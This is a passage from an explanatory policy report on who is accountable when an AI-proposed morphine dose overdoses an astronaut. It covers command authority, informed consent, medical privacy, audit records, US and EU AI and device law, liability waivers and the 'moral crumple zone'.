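| Person | Decision | What they should be able to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Released the update | Why testing missed the fault |
| Certifying official | Accepted a pump with no dose limit of its own | Why the remaining risk seemed acceptable |
| Flight surgeon | Allowed single doses of up to ten milligrams | Why the ceiling was five times the usual dose |
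| Commander | Kept the medical officer at work for 16 hours | Why the work couldn't wait |
| Crew medical officer | Approved the dose | What she checked and what the screen showed |
| Patient | Agreed before the flight to automated pain relief | Only what she understood when she agreed |

People use "accountable" to mean at least four things. The medical officer had the duty to decide that night, because the pump needed her approval. Everyone in the table whose choice made the overdose more likely has a duty to explain that choice. Employers handle discipline, which usually depends on whether someone broke a rule or was careless. Someone is legally liable if a court can punish them or make them pay.

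If the medical officer followed the procedure, she may owe a full explanation but deserve no discipline. The developer took no part in the decision at three in the morning but may be most at fault. The patient accepted the ordinary risks of morphine, but not necessarily the risk of a software fault that nobody had told her about. The AI can't take over any of these duties. Its logs may help people explain what happened, but it can't be dismissed or compensate the patient.

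### What a commander can order

The station partners agreed on a code of conduct for crews, and NASA made it part of US federal regulations in 2000, as 14 CFR 1214.403. According to eCFR's *Space Flight*, current as of 17 July 2026, the commander is the highest authority among the crew in orbit. She may use "any reasonable and necessary means" to carry out her responsibilities, which include the crew's safety, health and well-being. Her authority covers the station's equipment, the other crew members and everything they do aboard. It also covers their data and personal effects where safety requires it.

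The commander works under the flight director but can change the crew's routine on her own authority for urgent safety work, so she could have sent the medical officer to bed or ordered someone to stop the pump. Otherwise she should run the mission as the flight director instructs. Any dispute about how she uses her authority goes to the flight director as soon as practicable.

The commander's authority is less clear in medicine. The code gives "primary responsibility" for the crew's health to a Crew Surgeon, a flight surgeon whom the partners' medical panel assigns to each expedition. But the commander must also ensure the crew's health, and the code doesn't specify whose decision prevails if the two disagree about a treatment. The most sensible reading is that the surgeon decides what treatment is medically right, the commander decides what the crew and station can support, and the flight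 director settles any conflict. The Flight Rules, which record decisions the partners made in advance, may be more specific.

On NASA missions away from the station, other than those the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses, the commander has more power. Section 1214.702 gives her "absolute authority" to do what she judges necessary for the safety of everyone aboard, including the use of physical force. She answers to the flight director except in emergencies.

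The same rules could cause delays on a mission to Mars. Only NASA's Administrator, or someone the Administrator designates, can determine that a commander is unable to do her job. If the commander were the patient on morphine, the crew could wait 44 minutes for an answer, or two weeks during a solar conjunction. The Administrator could avoid this by designating someone aboard before launch.

### Orders about another person's device

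Neither set of rules addresses whether a commander may order a change to equipment that another crew member wears or has had implanted, and there appears to be no published case on the question.

In the case of the hearing aids that filtered out the carbon dioxide alarm, a commander could reasonably order the wearer to restore the old setting, because a missed alarm endangers the whole crew. The commander's power over personal effects probably covers hearing aids too. But the means must be necessary as well as reasonable. If the wearer can't bear the noise of the fan, the commander could leave the setting as it is and have her work beside a crewmate who can hear the alarm.

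An implant is part of someone's body, so an order to change it needs a much stronger reason. Suppose a new program for a cochlear implant would make radio calls clearer but gives the wearer headaches. If she refuses it, the commander may take her off radio duty. Having the AI install it anyway would be treatment without consent, which clearer radio calls would not justify. But if the battery in the external part of the implant overheated, the commander could order her to take that part off at once, since a fire would threaten everybody. Even the commander's "absolute authority" away from the station extends only to reasonable and necessary means.

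Anyone NASA sends to the station risks a fine and up to a year in prison for willfully violating the code or an order under it. A crew member who agrees to a change because she fears prosecution for refusing hasn't really consented to it. The commander should therefore make clear whether she is asking for consent or giving an order, and if it is an order, she should record her reason.

### Consent and advance instructions

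To consent to automated treatment, a patient needs to know what the AI can change and by how much, who can stop it, and what happens if it fails. She would learn very little of this from a general agreement to "automated care", which would also go out of date. If an update lets the AI control a second drug, someone should ask for her consent again, but a correction to the display wouldn't require it.

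The code of conduct requires written approval from an international review board and the crew member's written, informed consent before an experiment on her can start. She can withdraw at any time without giving a reason, and nobody may discipline her for it. The board, the Crew Surgeon, the flight director or the commander can also stop research that would endanger her.

The first AI to run a pump in orbit would probably be partly an experiment, so these rules should apply to it. The right to withdraw would then affect the design, because a patient can't safely leave the study in the middle of an infusion unless the crew can continue her treatment by hand. The code doesn't give the same protection to someone who refuses an AI's help with ordinary treatment, so she might worry that refusing would keep her off the next flight.

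In an emergency, physicians on Earth generally assume that an unconscious patient consents to treatment that would prevent death or serious harm, unless they know that she had refused it. That would justify giving the patient with the overdose a drug to reverse the morphine, but not leaving the AI in charge of her pump for the next two weeks, because someone has to ask for her consent once she can answer questions.

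Advance instructions can cover the time in between. Before the flight, a crew member might let the AI adjust her oxygen but not her opioids, name a deputy to speak for her, and describe when she would want the crew to stop treatment. The instructions should be stored aboard in a form the pump's software can check, and she should be able to change them during the mission.

*Applying Human Rating to the NASA-STD-3001*, a NASA overview, lists the health requirements that count toward human rating. They include comfort care for the dying, termination of care and a plan for a crew death. None of the requirements' titles mentions a crew member's advance instructions, though another requirement may include them.

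A crew member who wrote "no ventilator" may have been thinking of a permanent coma rather than two days' recovery from an overdose, so her deputy has to interpret her instructions. A patient's right to refuse treatment also doesn't give her a right to unlimited treatment. If treating her would use up oxygen the others need to get home, the commander has to consider them as well.

### Medical privacy

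Under the code, crew members may not use or disclose a crewmate's medical information without her consent, except as the immediate safety of the crew or station requires. Medical information includes readings from body sensors and private talks with doctors. The crewmate keeps access to her own data.

If a patient stops breathing, the AI can alert whoever is nearest. The commander needs to know that the patient can't work for three days and that the medical officer must stay with her, but may not need the diagnosis. A crew member whose hearing aids block an alarm may prefer to keep her hearing loss private, but until someone fixes the setting, her crewmates need to know that she may not hear the alarm.

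The developer will want the data too, to find the fault and perhaps to retrain the model. Finding the fault protects the crew, but retraining a commercial product is a different purpose and should need separate consent. Removing names won't help much, because in a crew of four everyone will know who had a kidney stone. Limiting who can open the file and logging each access would be more effective.

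### Who accepts the risk before launch

If the overdose had happened on the way to Mars, investigators would have asked who allowed a pump without its own dose limit. Under the rules in Bayt, the associate administrator who heads NASA's exploration systems directorate must endorse any waiver and is accountable for accepting the risk. Waivers of the main safety and control requirements also need the agreement of NASA's chiefs of safety, engineering, and health and medicine, and the director of Johnson Space Center. NASA's overall Associate Administrator then grants the human-rating certification.

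The crew are not on that list. The center director concurs "for crew risk acceptance", which seems to mean on their behalf. That is practical, since NASA may certify a spacecraft years before it chooses a crew. But the people who will depend on the pump should at least receive a list of its waivers and have a chance to object before they agree to fly.

Changes after certification can escape this scrutiny if no one recognises that they matter. If a change affects the certification, the program manager, the technical authorities and the center director must evaluate and approve it. If any of them thinks that it makes the crew less safe, the program has to go back to the Associate Administrator. But an update that alters how software reads a drug log might seem routine, and then none of these officials would see it.

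An official who accepts a risk isn't necessarily at fault when the harm occurs. He can defend his decision if he knew that a drug pump could deliver a lethal dose, compared it with the alternatives and recorded his reasons. But he couldn't have weighed the real risk if the developer withheld a failed test from him.

### A record of the change

Under requirement 5.2.9 in Bayt, people must be able to use health and status data from critical systems to resolve anomalies during and after a mission. The requirement is deliberately written not to include a recorder that would survive a crash. Each program decides what data to make available, with the agreement of its technical authorities.

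If the pump counts as a critical system, this would probably cover its flow rate and pressure. It doesn't explicitly cover the AI's proposal or the person who approved it. Pump data alone would show that the patient received too much morphine, but not whether the AI proposed a wrong dose, the officer typed one, or the pump misread a correct command.

A usable record would have to connect the whole chain. This is a proposal, with illustrative entries for the overdose.

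| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Inputs | 03:08: pain 8 out of 10; 14 breaths a minute; drug log shows 10 mg of morphine in the past 24 hours |
| Software | Dosing model version 4.2, installed 14 days ago; version of the limits file |
| Proposal | 10 mg over ten minutes, with the explanation as the screen displayed it |
| Authority | Medical officer approved at 03:10, within the flight surgeon's ceiling of 10 mg; she opened the dose screen but not the drug log |
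| Action | Pump started at 03:11 and delivered 1 mg a minute |
| Override | Medical officer pressed stop at 03:20, after 9 mg |
| Outcome | Breathing stopped at 03:20; reversal drug at 03:22; breathing resumed at 03:24 |

An investigator could see that the proposed dose equals the day's total and suspect the update. This works only if the computer saves the inputs exactly as the model received them, because someone may correct the log later. If the change had run under a standing authorisation, the "authority" line would show who wrote the authorisation, its conditions and when it expires.

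The AI's explanation belongs in the record because it shows what the officer read before she approved the dose. It is weaker evidence of why the AI chose ten milligrams, since a language model can produce a plausible reason that has little to do with how it reached its answer.

The record should also include refusals and expired requests, because without them nobody could work out how often the officer catches mistakes. File size isn't much of an obstacle, since 1,000 records of 20 kilobytes each would take 80 seconds to send at two megabits a second. One copy should be kept on separate hardware where neither the AI nor the crew can edit it.

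People may stop keeping honest records if they expect punishment for every mistake. A medical officer who feared for her job might leave out a dose she gave by hand, which would make the pump's next calculation wrong. Aviation partly addresses this problem through a confidential reporting system for pilots, run by NASA, and an FAA policy that generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. A similar approach could work for crews, as long as it didn't protect anyone who deliberately falsified a record.

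### AI law and medical-device law

In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which directs federal agencies to follow minimum risk practices for "high-impact" AI. According to Winston & Strawn's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*, agencies must presume AI is high-impact if it affects medical functions of devices or a patient's diagnosis or treatment. An AI that proposed morphine doses for NASA astronauts would fit that description.

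NASA would therefore have to test the system before use, monitor it and provide human oversight. According to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*, agencies had 365 days, until April 2026, to document their compliance. NASA would also have to report any waiver for a medical AI to OMB and disclose it publicly. The memorandum applies to agencies, not to a private company that flies its own customers. It also doesn't specify who the human overseer should be when the nearest physician is 20 light-minutes away.

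Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is more specific about oversight, requiring developers to design high-risk systems so that the people supervising them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, reject or reverse their output, and stop them. The morphine pump had a stop button and a confirmation step, but it is more doubtful whether a tired officer with one screen of information could understand the system's limits.

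These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The Act covers systems that companies sell or put into use in the EU, so it probably wouldn't apply to a pump that NASA bought in Texas and used in orbit. But if the manufacturer sold the same pump to hospitals in Germany, the pump would have to meet Article 14, and astronauts could benefit from the better design.

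Medical-device law leaves a similar gap. The FDA reviews devices that manufacturers market in the United States for particular uses. The evidence for a hospital pump would cover its use by trained nurses with patients on Earth, but not its use in weightlessness or under the control of another company's AI. The FDA doesn't generally regulate how a physician uses a device, so NASA itself would have to assess the new combination. The manufacturer would still have to report a serious injury that its pump may have contributed to, probably even if the injury happened in orbit.

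### Commercial flights

A passenger who pays a private company for a flight relies mainly on being told the risks. eCFR's *Human Space Flight Requirements* (14 CFR Part 460) requires the company to describe in writing each known hazard that could cause death, serious injury or loss of physical or mental function. The company must also state that unknown hazards exist and that the US government hasn't certified the vehicle as safe. The passenger can ask questions and then signs a consent form for that particular vehicle.

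Part 460 also requires the company or its crew to monitor and control the cabin's oxygen, carbon dioxide, pressure and temperature, and it requires a second oxygen supply for the flight crew. Before carrying a passenger, the company must verify in flight that the vehicle's hardware and software work together. These rules would cover an AI that managed the cabin air, but they don't address ventilators, infusion pumps or hearing aids. Signing to accept the risks of launch also doesn't give consent for an AI to choose a dose of morphine.

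The FAA's *Human Space Flight* explains that Congress has barred the agency, with a few exceptions, from regulating the safety of people aboard commercial spacecraft until 1 January 2028. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025) describes this as a "learning period" that lets companies mature without burdensome oversight. It also says that no federal agency regulates commercial activity in orbit, between launch and re-entry. A passenger who received an overdose on a private station would have to rely mostly on the company's policies and her contract.

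Recent proposals don't fill this gap. AVweb's *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules* describes proposals about when operators must abort a flight and the danger from spacecraft breaking up on re-entry. The FAA plans a broader overhaul of licensing in 2027.

Government astronauts on commercial vehicles have more protection. When a company carries a crew to the station for NASA, the FAA is responsible for the safety of the public and NASA for the safety of the crew. NASA can therefore use its contract to demand evidence about a medical AI, even though the FAA can't.

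### Who can claim compensation

Article 16 of the station partners' 1998 agreement contains a cross-waiver of liability, under which each partner gives up most claims against the others and their contractors for damage from station operations. Each partner must also require its own contractors and users to accept the same terms. Without the waiver, one broken module could lead to lawsuits among five space agencies and hundreds of companies.

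If the patient in the morphine case came from Japan and the pump from the United States, the waiver would prevent Japan's space agency from claiming the cost of her lost working time from NASA. The waiver doesn't cover claims by an injured person or her family for injury or death, or claims for willful misconduct, so she could still try to sue the pump's developer. She would have to find a court with jurisdiction, and she would need the record of the change to prove that the update caused her injury.

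An American astronaut employed by NASA who is injured at work would normally receive federal workers' compensation and couldn't also sue the government. Other people might be unable to sue over harm that occurs outside national territory. In *Smith v. United States* (1993), the Supreme Court held that a widow couldn't sue the government for negligence over her husband's death in Antarctica, because the relevant law excludes claims that arise in a foreign country. It is uncertain whether a court would treat a spacecraft the same way.

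Paying passengers sign reciprocal waivers. According to the Congressional Research Service, each party releases its claims against the others and accepts financial responsibility for its own injuries. The waivers concern licensed launches and re-entries, so they may not apply to a pump error in the middle of a long stay in orbit. The Federal Register rule *US Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act Incorporation* (2024) excludes government astronauts from the definition of "third party", the group whose claims a launch company's compulsory insurance covers.

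### Blame without control

The medical officer was the last person to touch the pump, so she is the easiest to blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone" because the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology, much as part of a car absorbs a crash. The officer couldn't have known about the fault in the update, and she had perhaps 40 hours of medical training and had just woken up. If NASA disciplined her and closed the case, the same software could propose the same dose to the next crew.

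A manufacturer may gain from a confirmation step that catches few errors, because it can attribute every mistake to the person who confirmed the change. The NTSB avoided this problem after the SpaceShipTwo crash by focusing on the company rather than the copilot. The crash also allowed the FAA to write new rules for the safety of people aboard, under an exception to the ban on such rules. The Congressional Research Service reports that the FAA wrote none and that the NTSB hadn't recommended any.

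Someone still has to be accountable for the decision. If six people share responsibility equally, a patient who needs help at night may have nobody to turn to. A named decision-maker has the authority to refuse a dose, and she has a reason to check it because she will have to explain her decision. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found some support for this in a simulated flight task. Students who expected to justify their overall performance or accuracy made fewer automation errors than those who didn't. But a student in a laboratory isn't exhausted, and accountability would not have shown the officer a fault that her screen concealed.

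Both arguments can be right if people are responsible for what they control. An investigator could ask whether the officer had the information to recognise the error, enough time to act on it and a working way to refuse. She had the time and the refusal button. She could also have noticed that ten milligrams was five times the previous dose, if the screen showed the two together or her training had taught her to compare them. In that case she may be responsible for not comparing the doses, but the developer is responsible for the update, the flight surgeon for the ceiling and the commander for the 16-hour day.

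Whoever owns a decision must also be able to give it up. A medical officer who knows she is too tired to judge a dose should be able to hand the decision to her deputy without penalty. When nobody can respond in time, such as when an oxygen valve sticks while the whole crew is asleep, it would be dishonest to list the medical officer as the supervisor. The people who had already authorised an automatic switch to a reserve tank should answer for that decision.
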